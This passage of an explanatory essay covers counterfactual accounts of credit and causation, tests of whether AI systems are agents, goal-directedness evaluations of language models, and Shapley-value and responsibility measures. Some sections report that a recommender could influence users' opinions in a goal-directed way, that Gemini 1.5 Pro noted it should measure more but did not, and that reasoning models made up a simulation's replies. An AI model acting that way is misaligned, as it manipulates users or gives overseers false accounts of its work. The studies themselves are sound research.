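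Hard work is often good evidence that someone wants a result, but when the blue agent's effort didn't match its intention, people relied more on the intention. This counts against the view that we praise effort for its own sake, although moving blocks around a screen may be a poor test of how we regard years of hard work.

In cases of double prevention, people are also more likely to say that someone caused an outcome if she removed the obstacle to it deliberately rather than by accident. Gerstenberg's explanation is that someone who intends an outcome would have adapted if circumstances had changed, so the outcome depended on her more robustly. If the barge had drifted another way, Omar would presumably have gone after it, whereas a tug that bumped it aside by chance would not have.

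### Which alternatives people consider

We can imagine countless ways events might have gone differently, but we consider only a few. *A counterfactual explanation for the action effect in causal judgment* (Henne, Niemi and colleagues, 2019) uses this to explain why people usually see actions as more causal than inactions. In one story, Ned's motorboat starts only if the motor is in the lock position. Some participants read that Ned moved it there, and others read that he found it there and left it alone. Both groups then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that the boat started because of what Ned did or didn't do.

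The first two experiments had 806 participants each, and the third had 1,695. In the overdetermined versions, the boat's gear was in neutral, which was also enough to make it start.

| | Average agreement: action | Average agreement: inaction |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: one condition needed | 6.25 | 5.75 |
| Second experiment: either of two conditions enough | 2.72 | 4.11 |
| Third experiment, new stories: both conditions needed | 6.25 | 5.51 |
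| Third experiment, new stories: either condition enough | 3.26 | 4.50 |

Henne and colleagues propose that we more readily imagine an action undone than an inaction replaced by an action. When Ned moves the motor, we imagine that he hadn't and ask whether moving it was necessary to start the boat. It wasn't, because the gear was in neutral, so we give his action a low rating. When he leaves the motor alone, we are less inclined to imagine him moving it, so we pay more attention to whether its position was enough to start the boat, which it was. If people looked only for a physical push, by contrast, they should always rate actions above inactions.

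The pattern appeared in both sets of stories, but the evidence for this explanation is indirect. Henne and colleagues also asked people how relevant the alternatives seemed. Early results were encouraging, but in a replication these ratings did not explain why people judged actions and inactions differently. The explanation may be wrong, or people may consider alternatives without being able to report which ones.

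The overdetermined stories favour the difference view of credit, at least for cases like Ned's. The gear was in neutral before he touched anything, so the boat was going to start anyway, like the ball that was already heading for the gate. In the group of stories that included Ned's, adding a second sufficient condition lowered average agreement that the action produced the result from 6.25 in the first experiment to 2.72 in the second, below the neutral point of 4.

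Quillien and Lucas (2023) propose a more general account, in which people imagine alternatives that were fairly likely to begin with and not too different from what happened, then judge how strongly the cause and the outcome are associated across those alternatives. In many cases, this strength is the correlation between the two.

Suppose a grant needs approval from two referees. One approves a tenth of applications and the other independently approves nine-tenths, and this time both approve. If we imagine alternatives in those proportions, the grant's correlation is 0.94 with the strict referee's approval and 0.10 with the lenient referee's. So we would say that the applicant won because the strict referee approved. If one approval had been enough, the two correlations would swap. Experiments have found the same reversal in people's judgments. People usually pick the rarer event as the cause,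 but tend to pick the more common one when either would have been enough.

On this account, a person's credit can depend on how often other people do their part. This may describe our judgements well, but it would be an odd way to decide how much to pay the referees.

Timing also affects judgements of cause. According to *Counterfactual thinking and recency effects in causal judgment* (2021), people are more likely to attribute a basketball win to the last basket than to the first, but this preference reverses in overdetermined cases. If the team won by one point, every basket was needed, so people who favour the last basket give its scorer more credit than the difference view can justify.

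Debate between theories of how people judge causes has centered on double prevention, in which someone stops another person from preventing an outcome. In one story, Mike knocks a bottle, Jack is about to catch it, and Peter accidentally bumps into Jack, so the bottle falls and spills. The spill depended on both Mike and Peter, but people tend to see Mike as more of a cause. Henne and O'Neill confirmed this difference in a series of experiments (*Double Prevention, Causal Judgments, and Counterfactuals*, 2022). They also found that people were less willing to say that the outcome depended on someone in Peter's position than on someone in Mike's, which partly explains the difference.

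Thanawala and Erb (2024) reported that the order of events also changes judgements about double prevention, and concluded that people use a concept of causation as production. In *A counterfactual explanation for recency effects in double prevention scenarios*, Quillien, O'Neill and Henne (2025) reply that the order may instead change how readily people imagine each event not happening. With that assumption, an existing counterfactual model reproduces the whole pattern. The results can therefore be explained without a separate concept of production, though people may still have one.

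People may also imagine a different alternative from the no-effort case that the difference view needs, which rules out reasoning backwards from Ada's inaction to its likely cause. *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning* (Navarre, Quillien and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of a model with existing data on human judgements, and the version that fitted best included such backward reasoning. Someone who says that Ada's ship would have been safe without her may have pictured her idle because the port was closed, so we should ask what they imagined.

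### What people take determinism to mean

People who accept the idle argument reason that if an outcome is settled, their decision has no effect on it. Eddy Nahmias and Dylan Murray suspected that many people reason the same way when they read about determinism. In *Experimental Philosophy on Free Will* (2010), they described universes in which earlier events determine everything that happens. They asked whether people there could be free and responsible, and whether their beliefs, desires and decisions had any effect on what they did.

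Participants who denied that people in a deterministic universe could be responsible tended to say that those people's decisions had no effect, while participants who thought that decisions still had effects tended to accept responsibility. Nahmias and Murray called the mistake of thinking that decisions have no effect "bypassing", because it treats determinism as a force that goes around a person's mind. They argued that much of the apparent conflict between determinism and responsibility depends on this mistake.

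In *The Lesson of Bypassing* (2013), David Rose and Shaun Nichols used statistical models to compare the possible directions of influence between the two answers. The results fitted better if people first concluded that nobody was responsible and then said that decisions had no effect. Rose and Nichols suggested that people think a real decision must be undetermined. A determined universe would then contain no real decisions, so people could say that decisions have no effect there without misunderstanding determinism. Gunnar Björnsson also challenged the finding in 2014, with new data in which people who thought determinism removes responsibility did not generally think that it bypasses the mind.

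People can also misread these stories in the opposite direction. In 2020 Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues re-examined two well-known studies in which most participants had said that people in a determined world could be responsible. Many participants had assumed that those people could have acted differently even with exactly the same past. So such surveys are weak evidence about whether ordinary people think determinism and responsibility are compatible. But they suggest it is useful to ask anyone who calls Ada's work an illusion whether they mean that she couldn't have done otherwise or that her steering had no effect on the ship.

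Belief in free will may also affect how often people think about alternatives. Jessica Alquist and colleagues reported in 2015 that people with a stronger belief in free will had more thoughts about what might have been, especially about how they could have done better themselves. Someone who believes everything is settled might therefore be less likely to ask what would have happened without Ada.

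Some of their studies measured belief in free will, and others tried to change it. Trying to change the belief could show that it affects people's thoughts, but this method has a poor record. In a meta-analysis of 145 experiments, Oliver Genschow and colleagues found that attempts to weaken the belief had a small effect on it, and they found little evidence of further effects.

### Feeling in control

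Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the experience of bringing something about. According to a widely held theory, it arises when the results of a movement match what the brain predicted. If so, successful prediction usually strengthens the feeling of control, whereas we would expect it to weaken that feeling if agency were a kind of unpredictability. People also report feeling effort when they have to correct a movement that keeps going wrong.

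Neither feeling is a reliable guide to results. People have reported a sense of effort when trying to move paralysed limbs that stayed still. Ruth's work presumably felt much the same as Ada's at the time, although it made far less difference to whether the ship arrived.

Eugenia Kulakova and colleagues reported evidence in 2017 that people's sense of agency depends partly on whether they can compare what happened with what would have happened if they had acted differently.

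In *Agency and goal-directed choice*, Liljeholm (2021) proposes a way to measure how much control a situation offers. Earlier theories of goal-directed behaviour used the probability of a reward if you act minus its probability if you don't. If the reward is safe arrival, this equals the pilots' credit on the difference view, 0.88 for Ada and 0.01 for Ruth.

Liljeholm objects that this confuses what your actions can do with what you want. Suppose a machine has one button that gives you food 70% of the time and another that gives you water 70% of the time, and otherwise you get nothing. A second machine has two buttons that each give food 35% of the time and water 35% of the time. If you are equally hungry and thirsty, all four buttons are worth the same to you, but only the first machine lets you switch from food to water once you have eaten.

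Her measure, *instrumental divergence*, quantifies this difference. We average the two actions' probabilities for each outcome, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each action's probabilities are from that average, and take the mean of the two results. In bits, the score for two actions runs from 0, when they give the same outcome probabilities, to 1, when they never lead to the same outcome. The first machine scores 0.7 and the second scores 0.

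People seem to value this kind of control. Norton and Liljeholm scanned people's brains while they chose between gambling rooms that differed in their payouts and in how much the results of the gambles differed from each other (their divergence). In some rooms players could choose freely, and in others they had to alternate between the gambles. A model that treated divergence as a reward in itself predicted their room choices better than models based only on money. People who gave divergence more weight showed a stronger response to it in a brain region that other studies have linked to telling one's own effects from outside events. These results show that people seek out control, but not that they deserve more credit when they have it.

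The divergence between steering and doing nothing is 0.69 bits for Ada and 0.0007 for Ruth. But suppose Ruth could have chosen either of two berths and brought the ship safely into whichever she chose 98% of the time. The divergence between choosing one berth and choosing the other is 0.98 bits. Ruth would then have had almost complete control over where the ship tied up, even though she had almost none over whether it arrived.

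## Deciding whether an AI system is an agent

Suppose the harbour replaces Ada with software that steers ships just as well. Before crediting the software with a safe arrival, we may want to know whether it is an agent or just equipment, like the rudder. On the standard philosophical conception, agency depends on having intentions, and it is hard to establish whether a computer program has them. Several groups of AI researchers have instead looked for tests based on how a system behaves and how it would behave if circumstances were different.

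### A counterfactual about behaviour

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent in this sense, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not behave differently if the pipe were wider.

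On the difference view, credit depends on what would have happened to the *outcome*, whereas this definition of agency depends on what would have happened to the system's *policy*, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. If someone had connected the wheel backwards on Ruth's ship, she would soon have noticed and turned it the other way, so she is an agent although the result hardly depended on her. The same would be true of software in her place, with or without a relief pilot. The rock, by contrast, is not an agent, even though the flow through the pipe depends entirely on it.

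### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues test for agency by drawing a causal model with an extra layer. They illustrate it with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 75% chance of ending up on the side it chose and a 25% chance of slipping to the other side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time.

The ordinary variables are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a *mechanism* that determines how it depends on its causes. The mechanism for the position is how the ice affects the mouse, for getting the cheese it is where the cheese usually lies, and for the choice it is the mouse's decision rule. An experimenter changes one of the first two mechanisms, holds the other fixed, and sees whether the decision rule changes.

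If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Mouse ends up where it chose | Cheese on the right | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance after choosing left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% | right |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% | left |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% | left |
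| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% | right |

In the first row, a mouse that turns right out of habit does as well as a cheese-seeking mouse. They differ in the second and third rows, where only the cheese-seeker switches to the left.

The mouse must have a chance to learn that the cheese has moved. Moving it once, without warning, shows nothing about the mouse's goal, so the experimenter has to keep the new arrangement for many trials, until the mouse's behaviour settles.

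The method also separates goals from means. Suppose the experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether the mouse gets cheese, regardless of where it ends up. If the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. The experimenter can also check whether the mouse stops responding to the cheese's usual location when its choices have no effect on anything. If it still responds, something other than the effects of its choices explains the response.

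An experimenter can still test whether a system is an agent when a backup guarantees the outcome. If a keeper always hands a mouse the cheese it misses, the mouse gets cheese whatever it does and might stop caring which way it goes. But the experimenter can send the keeper away, move the cheese and see whether the mouse follows it.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their method correctly identifies the agents and their goals under the demanding assumptions that the experimenter can change every mechanism and that the agents always choose the best option available. A mouse that wanted cheese but was too slow to learn about the ice could fail part of the test.

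The method can reveal influence that a simpler model misses. Researchers had proposed training an online content recommender to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that such user models often come from records of past clicks. If people's opinions shifted differently in response to recommendations, those records would differ, and the system would learn a different policy. By their test, the system could therefore be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

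### Adaptation in training and in use

A thermostat turns on a heater when the room is cold. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on and make the room colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat by itself is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as one.

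They treat reinforcement learning the same way. A program trained in a different environment would have learned a different policy, so the training process is an agent. Once training ends and the policy is frozen, the program generally no longer adapts when the effects of its actions change, so it is not an agent by itself.

This seems to exclude a language model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed while people use it. But suppose harbour staff tell such a model at the start of a voyage that the wheel works backwards, and it reverses all its helm orders. Whether its decision rule has changed depends on what we count as the rule. The warning is just another input if the rule is the whole function from text to the next word, but it changes the rule if we mean how the system turns compass readings into helm orders on this voyage.

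We use the second description for people. When Ada hears that the wheel works backwards, we say she changes how she steers, even if her brain was always disposed to react to that warning in that way. Kenton and colleagues regard humans as easy to test because we can tell them in words that their actions now have different effects. It would be inconsistent to count this as adaptation in Ada but not in a language model merely because the model's weights are fixed.

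In a forum post on agency and causation, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree. A species may evolve warmer fur over many generations, while a person who feels cold puts on a coat. They use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's ranking, which orders agents by whether they adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. They think language models probably belong in the last and highest group, since these models learn from people in training and can learn some things from a prompt.

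The harbour could run a harder test by reversing the wheel without warning the software. To pass, the software would have to detect the reversal from the ship's movements. Software that adapted only when warned would still be adapting in use, but the harbour would need somebody to spot the problem.

### Copies, reruns and exact forecasts

Engineers can copy an AI system and run the copy first. If the copy receives the same input and random numbers as the original, and the hardware and software behave identically, it will produce the same output. The engineers can then know exactly what the original will do, which may seem to show that the system doesn't really choose.

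There are good reasons to think that a predictable system can still be an agent. MacDermott and colleagues require that an agent have more than one option, but not that its decision be uncaused or unpredictable. If a system makes the same decision in an identical rerun, that doesn't show it lacked options, because it had no new reason to choose differently. To find out whether it would have chosen differently, engineers have to change its situation.

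Whether a successful forecast is evidence of agency depends on how the forecaster made it. She can predict a system from its mechanism, by following each step of the computation or by running a copy. This works equally well for a thermostat, so its success is no evidence either way about agency. She can also predict a system from its goals. Suppose she has never seen the harbour software's code but knows that its goal is to reach berth four by noon. She predicts that it will take the northern channel if a dredger blocks the southern one, and speed up if fog has delayed it. If such predictions keep coming true in new conditions, the software's predictability is evidence that it is an agent.

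This evidence is easier to collect for software, because engineers can copy it halfway through a simulated voyage and block the channel for only one copy. If everything else is identical, any difference in steering is due to the blockage. The results are only as reliable as the simulation, but they give direct evidence about a counterfactual that we can usually only infer for people.

A spare copy ready to take over is also a backup. It may reduce how much the running copy raises the chance of arrival, but it doesn't change how the running copy would respond to a blocked channel.

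### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a score, which they calculate as follows:

1. Choose a possible goal, such as getting cheese.
2. For each level of success the system could have at that goal, find the most random behaviour that would achieve it. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and how good it is at pursuing it.
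3. Pick the level that best predicts what the system actually does, and take the average logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the system's choices.
4. Subtract the figure for guessing at random.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives the cheese side a probability of 80%. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the side the mouse chooses is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Giving each side a probability of 50% yields ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19.

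| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The most predictable mouse gets the highest score, and the mouse that moves at random gets zero. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also gets the highest score, because its consistency isn't due to chance either. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who objects to this could make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

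The score doesn't measure how much difference a system makes. Multiplying the value of every outcome by the same number doesn't change the score, so even a tiny advantage is enough to reveal a goal. If Ada and Ruth can each either steer or do nothing, and both always steer, each scores 0.69 for the goal of bringing her ship in, even though Ada's steering makes far more difference than Ruth's.

A backup would change Ruth's score only if it made the ship equally likely to arrive whatever she did. She would then score zero for its arrival, because MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect. The mouse with the keeper scores zero for getting cheese for the same reason. MacDermott and colleagues score the mouse only in its present surroundings, but the method in *Discovering Agents* also tests it in different ones, so that method can still identify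 the mouse as an agent.

MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure on simple programs that had to cross a windy grid without falling off a cliff. Programs that made more random moves scored lower. Scores for the intended goal also fell when the target was enlarged from one square to as many as four, because success was easier and therefore weaker evidence that a program was aiming at the target. Scores stayed high when the researchers instead used whichever goal fitted best, because the programs were heading for the nearest target squares and a goal that included only those squares predicted their moves well.

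A high score can still be misleading. If we pretend that the rock in the pipe could either block the water or let it through, we can predict its behaviour perfectly by assuming that it aims to reduce the flow. Widening the pipe would expose the mistake, but the score covers only conditions in which the system has been observed. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that interventions like those in *Discovering Agents* might separate real goals from ones that merely fit the behaviour. They also point out that this earlier method gives only a yes-or-no answer and relies on the modeller to label the mechanisms by hand.

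Another difficulty, especially for language models, is that any system that always gives the same output in the same situation can get the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly that output. Measuring a language model against its own text would therefore reveal very little about whether it is an agent. Effects outside the text are a better measure, such as whether the ship it is steering reaches its berth.

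### Tests on language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how far language models use the abilities they have to pursue a goal they are given. Their score is:

(actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, the model's measuring skills would allow 18 cm, and it averages 17 cm. Its score is (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow.

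Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities by testing the parts of a task separately. They gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic a simulated set of three to five blocks and ran each task 30 times per setting in March and April 2025. A measuring tool gave readings with a typical error of 10%, so a careful builder would measure each block several times.

Every model took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but took none and built a poor tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved results, but not to the level its abilities would have allowed.

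The scores differed from ordinary measures of performance. In another task, the models had to plan and build two towers of nearly equal height while the simulation replaced 20% of their actions with random ones. None did this perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high because they built about as well as when building was their only task. GPT-4o built almost perfectly when that was its only task but did no better than the others on the whole task, so it scored lower.

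A low score does not necessarily mean that a model lacks goals. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and a model that pursues those aims will take fewer measurements. The figures also provide little evidence about more recent systems. Everitt and colleagues tried models that reason at length before answering, but left them out of the results because these models often made up the simulation's replies.

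A more recent study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested a model that does reason before each move. The model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, had to find its way through mazes that it could see in full. Its moves became less accurate as the mazes got larger and had more walls. But rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to familiar layouts.

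They then added a key to some of the mazes.

| Maze | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| Key needed to unlock a door | 100% | 100% |
| Key present but no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally short routes, with a useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two routes without a key | 75.5% | – |

The first two rows come close to the kind of experiment that *Discovering Agents* calls for. The model's weights were the same in both mazes, but it picked up the key far less often when there was no door to unlock. If it had simply been drawn to keys, removing the door should have made little difference. Some attraction remained, though, because 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key when there was no door, and when there were two routes it tended to choose the one with the key. The model could see whether there was a door, so the experiment doesn't test whether it would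 discover for itself that its actions had new effects.

Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone is not enough to show whether a model is pursuing a goal. A model pursuing the goal may fail because the maze is too hard, and a model with some other goal may do well in a test because passing serves that goal. So they also trained small programs to read information from the model's internal activity. From this they recovered a rough map of where the model and the goal were, and the model's moves broadly agreed with the map. A wrong move that would have been right if the map were accurate looks like a mistake made in pursuit of the goal, although it would look aimless to an observer who saw only the maze.

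### Whether agency depends on a frame

Each of these tests depends on choices about how to describe the system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this is unavoidable. They define agency in four parts, based largely on earlier work by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each part requires a decision that the facts about the system don't settle. They call these four decisions together a reference frame.

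| Property of an agent | What we have to decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It is separate from its surroundings | Where its boundary lies | A person using a stick, with or without the stick |
| It is the source of its own actions | Which causal variables to include | A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it |
| It has goals or norms | Which goals are meaningful | A broken thermostat stuck at 20°, whose "goal" could be 20° |
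| It adapts its behaviour to pursue them | Which changes count as adapting | A fixed policy that gives different outputs for different inputs |

For a language model, we could draw the boundary around the weights alone, or include the prompt, its tools or its training process. The model's response to a warning about the wheel illustrates the fourth decision, since the response counts as adaptation only if we treat the warning as changing the rule.

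Kenton and colleagues use a simple example to show how the choice of variables matters. A designer draws a blueprint, a factory makes a thermometer from it, and the thermometer gives correct readings. If the model includes all three stages, their method labels the blueprint as a decision and correct readings as its goal. If we leave out the blueprint, the method labels the thermometer as the decision. If we leave out only the readings, it labels the thermometer as the goal.

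Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary. If they are right, there is no fact, independent of the frame, about whether the harbour's software is an agent. Its maker could call it an agent when it brings a ship in safely and a tool when it sinks one, and neither description would be wrong. Whether the software deserves credit would then depend on who chose the frame.

But their argument shows only that we need *some* frame, not that every frame is equally good. Speed also depends on a frame. A passenger asleep on Ada's ship is at rest relative to the ship and moving relative to the quay, and her speed is a matter of fact once we specify the frame. The three descriptions of the thermometer are also compatible. In each, somebody designed a thermometer for a purpose, but the descriptions include different parts of that process.

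### A condition on how a system processes information

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system itself. They look for a condition in the system's internal workings, and divide systems into three classes:

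- **Class I** systems react to their present input and have no memory. Kagan and colleagues include simple thermostats and reflexes.
- **Class II** systems have a memory of past inputs, but the rule by which they process information never changes.
- **Class III** systems change that rule as a result of their own activity.

In the simplest Class III system, the output at each step is the current rule applied to the current input, plus some noise. A second rule, *G*, then uses the current rule and the output to produce the rule for the next step. Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though being Class III isn't enough to make a system an agent.

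They illustrate the difference with a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. They first simulated an ordinary memristor with a regularly alternating voltage. Its graph of current against voltage settled into the same loop every cycle, which showed memory without adaptation. They then simulated one that adjusts its own sensitivity according to its recent activity. Its loop drifted over time, so the same voltage gradually came to have a different effect.

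This test can be run on very different kinds of system, but it still requires a frame. The rule *G* that adjusts the second memristor never changes. If we count the device's sensitivity as part of its memory, the device has a larger memory and a fixed rule, which puts it in Class II. It is in Class III only if we count its sensitivity as part of the rule, and this choice is the decision about adaptation that Abel and colleagues describe.

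The same decision affects language models, which Kagan and colleagues don't classify. They list recurrent neural networks, which feed their internal state back into later steps, as Class III. After training, the weights of such a network are usually fixed and only its internal state changes. If that change is enough for Class III, a language model that takes its own earlier output as input for the next word seems to qualify too. If only changes to the weights count, neither qualifies in ordinary use.

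### Choosing a frame

Someone who thinks some frames are better than others can appeal to several constraints. Kenton and colleagues recommend variables that represent things we care about and know how to measure and change. The possible values of each variable should cover every case without overlapping, and no value of one variable should logically rule out a value of another. These rules exclude some of the stranger examples, such as the rock that "decides" to block the pipe. Nobody can say what it would take to change that decision while leaving the rock as it is, so it should not be a variable in the model.

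Abel and colleagues suggest that we might also choose frames by how well they help us predict or explain. If a thermostat is stuck at 20°, we learn nothing more about it by saying that it wants 20°. If we treat a working thermostat as having the goal of keeping the room at 20°, we can predict what it will do when someone opens a window. Similarly, if we treat the model in the maze as having the goal of reaching the target square, we can predict that it will fetch the key when a door is in the way, and usually leave the key otherwise.

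The right frame also depends on why we are asking. Harbour operators who want to know whether their software could handle an unfamiliar ship should consider the software as installed, and test whether it adapts in use. If they want to know why the software heads for berths at all, they have to include its training. The software might be an agent when its training is included but not when it is considered as installed, and both answers would be useful.

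People who disagree about credit should agree on the frame before they know which answer it leads to, and they should use the same frame for people and machines. Someone who counts Ada's years of learning as part of Ada, but doesn't count the software's training as part of the software, has favoured Ada before comparing how the two steer.

These constraints still leave hard cases, especially when people and AI systems work together. Kenton and colleagues' method groups decisions by the goals they serve. When they applied it to a robot helping a human get what the human wanted, it labelled the two as a single agent because they shared a goal. They regard this as an error and hope to correct it, perhaps by taking into account what each of the two remembers. Until then, if Ada and the software steered a ship together, the method would count them as one agent, and a harbour master couldn't use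 it to work out how much of the credit is Ada's.

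## Dividing credit among several people and AI systems

If Ada and the harbour's software steer a ship together, the harbour master can apply the difference view to each by asking how much worse the ship's chances of arriving would have been without Ada, and then without the software. Both answers may be correct, but they are not shares of a single total, because they can add up to more than the ship's whole chance of arriving, or to zero.

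### Why the differences don't add up

Suppose a ship is stuck on a mudbank. Omar's tug and Lena's tug both pull at it, and it comes free. Count the rescue as 1. If the job takes both tugs, the ship would have stayed on the mud without Omar, and also without Lena, so each made a difference of 1. That makes 2 for a single rescue. If either tug was strong enough alone, the ship would have come free without Omar, and also without Lena, so each made a difference of 0, although the ship would still be stuck if both had stayed at home. (This is overdetermination, which defeats the but-for test of causation for the same reason.)

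*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives examples of both problems. Alice and Bob each donate $1,000 to a project that costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good. The project needs both donations, so each can claim all 15 units, and their claims add up to 30. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at roughly the same time. Each gets 0 credit, because the other would have invented it anyway.

An essay on charity, *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, denies that credit totalling more than 100% is a problem. If two out of three judges vote for a debater, her victory depends on both of those judges and on her, so all three people can claim full credit for it. This is a fair reply if each figure measures only what would have been lost without that person. But a shipowner dividing one bonus between Omar and Lena can't pay each of them the full amount.

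### Shapley values

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a joint result. It treats people as joining the group one at a time. A person's Shapley value is how much the group's result improves when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining.

| Order of joining | It takes both tugs: Omar adds | Lena adds | Either tug is enough: Omar adds | Lena adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
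| Omar, then Lena | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lena, then Omar | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In symbols, if *v*(S) is what a group S would achieve without anyone else, then

value of person *i* = average over all orders of [*v*(S with *i*) − *v*(S)]

where S is whoever joined before *i* in that order.

These values add up to what the whole group achieves. People who contribute equally to every group get equal values, and someone who adds nothing to any group gets nothing. If the group runs two separate projects, a person's value for both is the sum of the values for each. The main argument for using this rule is that no other rule has all four properties.

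Averaging also removes the advantage of contributing last. Sempere imagines Alice waiting until Bob has paid his $1,000, so that she can claim all 15 units for completing the project. Under Shapley's rule she gains nothing by waiting, because each of them gets 7.5 either way.

But the shares depend on how we count the parties. Sempere describes a state government that provides vaccinations and a charity whose reminders bring in 500,000 more people. If the government is one party, the charity's share is half, or 250,000. If we count ten government agencies separately, and the vaccinations need all ten, the charity's share falls to an eleventh, or about 45,000. This is a serious difficulty with AI systems, since ten copies of one program could count as one party or as ten.

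### Counting people who stood by

A more basic problem is what counts as joining. Ruth's ship had a 10% chance of arriving with nobody at the helm, a 97% chance with only the relief pilot available, and a 98% chance with Ruth. If joining means being available, Ruth adds 0.88 when she joins first and 0.01 when she joins second, for an average of 0.445. The relief pilot adds 0.87 when he joins first and nothing when second, for an average of 0.435. He therefore gets nearly half the credit even though he spent the passage in his cabin. If joining means taking the helm that morning, only Ruth joined, and she gets the whole 0.88.

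Sempere accepts a result of the first kind. In his example, a charity promotes iodised salt, and another organisation would have done so if the charity had not existed. The charity's but-for credit is 0, but he gives it a Shapley value of one half. The other half has to go to the organisation that would have replaced it, which did none of the work.

His example of hiring has the same feature. An organisation has a post worth 100 units and three equally good applicants with nothing else to do. The organisation gets 75 units of the credit and each applicant gets 8.3, so the applicant who got the job and did it for years receives the same credit as each of the two who never started.

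A standby performs a real service, and harbours have good reason to pay relief pilots, but this doesn't justify these shares, because the Shapley value is a poor measure of that service. If Ruth has a 1% chance of collapsing before she starts, having a relief pilot aboard raises the ship's chance of arriving by 0.01 × 0.87, or 0.0087. His Shapley value of 0.435 is fifty times as large, because in half the orders of joining he boards the ship before Ruth does.

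### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* proposes a measure that treats an idle backup differently. The measure builds on the earlier Halpern–Pearl definition of causation. If *N* is the smallest number of facts we would have to change before the outcome depended on a particular person, that person's degree of responsibility is 1/(*N* + 1). Anyone who wasn't a cause gets 0.

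Suppose a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. No single vote was decisive, but if five voters had switched, the count would have been 6–5 and each of the remaining six votes would have been decisive. Each voter's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/(5 + 1), or 1/6. If the candidate had won 6–5, each of the winner's six voters would have been decisive without any changes, and each would have a degree of 1.

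For the thrown stones, Chockler and Halpern give Suzy 1/2 and Billy 0, since his stone never hit the bottle. Suzy gets only 1/2 because the breaking depends on her throw only if we suppose that Billy didn't throw. She would get 1 if we instead held fixed the fact that Billy's stone didn't hit, since that changes nothing that actually happened. But we would then have to imagine his accurate throw missing an intact bottle, and they suggest ruling such situations out. By the same reasoning, Ruth gets 1 if we may imagine a relief pilot who ignores an empty bridge and 1/2 if we may not, and the relief pilot gets 0 either way.

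| | But-for credit | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of two tugs, when it takes both | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Each of two tugs, when either is enough | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Each winning voter, 6–5 | 1 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Each winning voter, 11–0 | 0 | 1/11 | 1/6 |
| An idle backup | 0 | up to 1/2 if being available counts, otherwise 0 | 0 |

(The Shapley values for the votes treat only the people who voted for the winner as having joined.)

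Degrees of responsibility are not shares of credit, because they need not add up to 1. Six voters who each have a degree of 1 have a total of 6. The degrees also ignore how much each person contributed. Halpern describes one voter who controls 1,000 votes and another who controls only one, both voting for the winner. If the large block can be split 500–500, this single change makes the other vote decisive, so the voter who controls it has a degree of 1/2. A shipowner who divided a bonus by this measure would pay far too much to a rowing boat that helped a tug.

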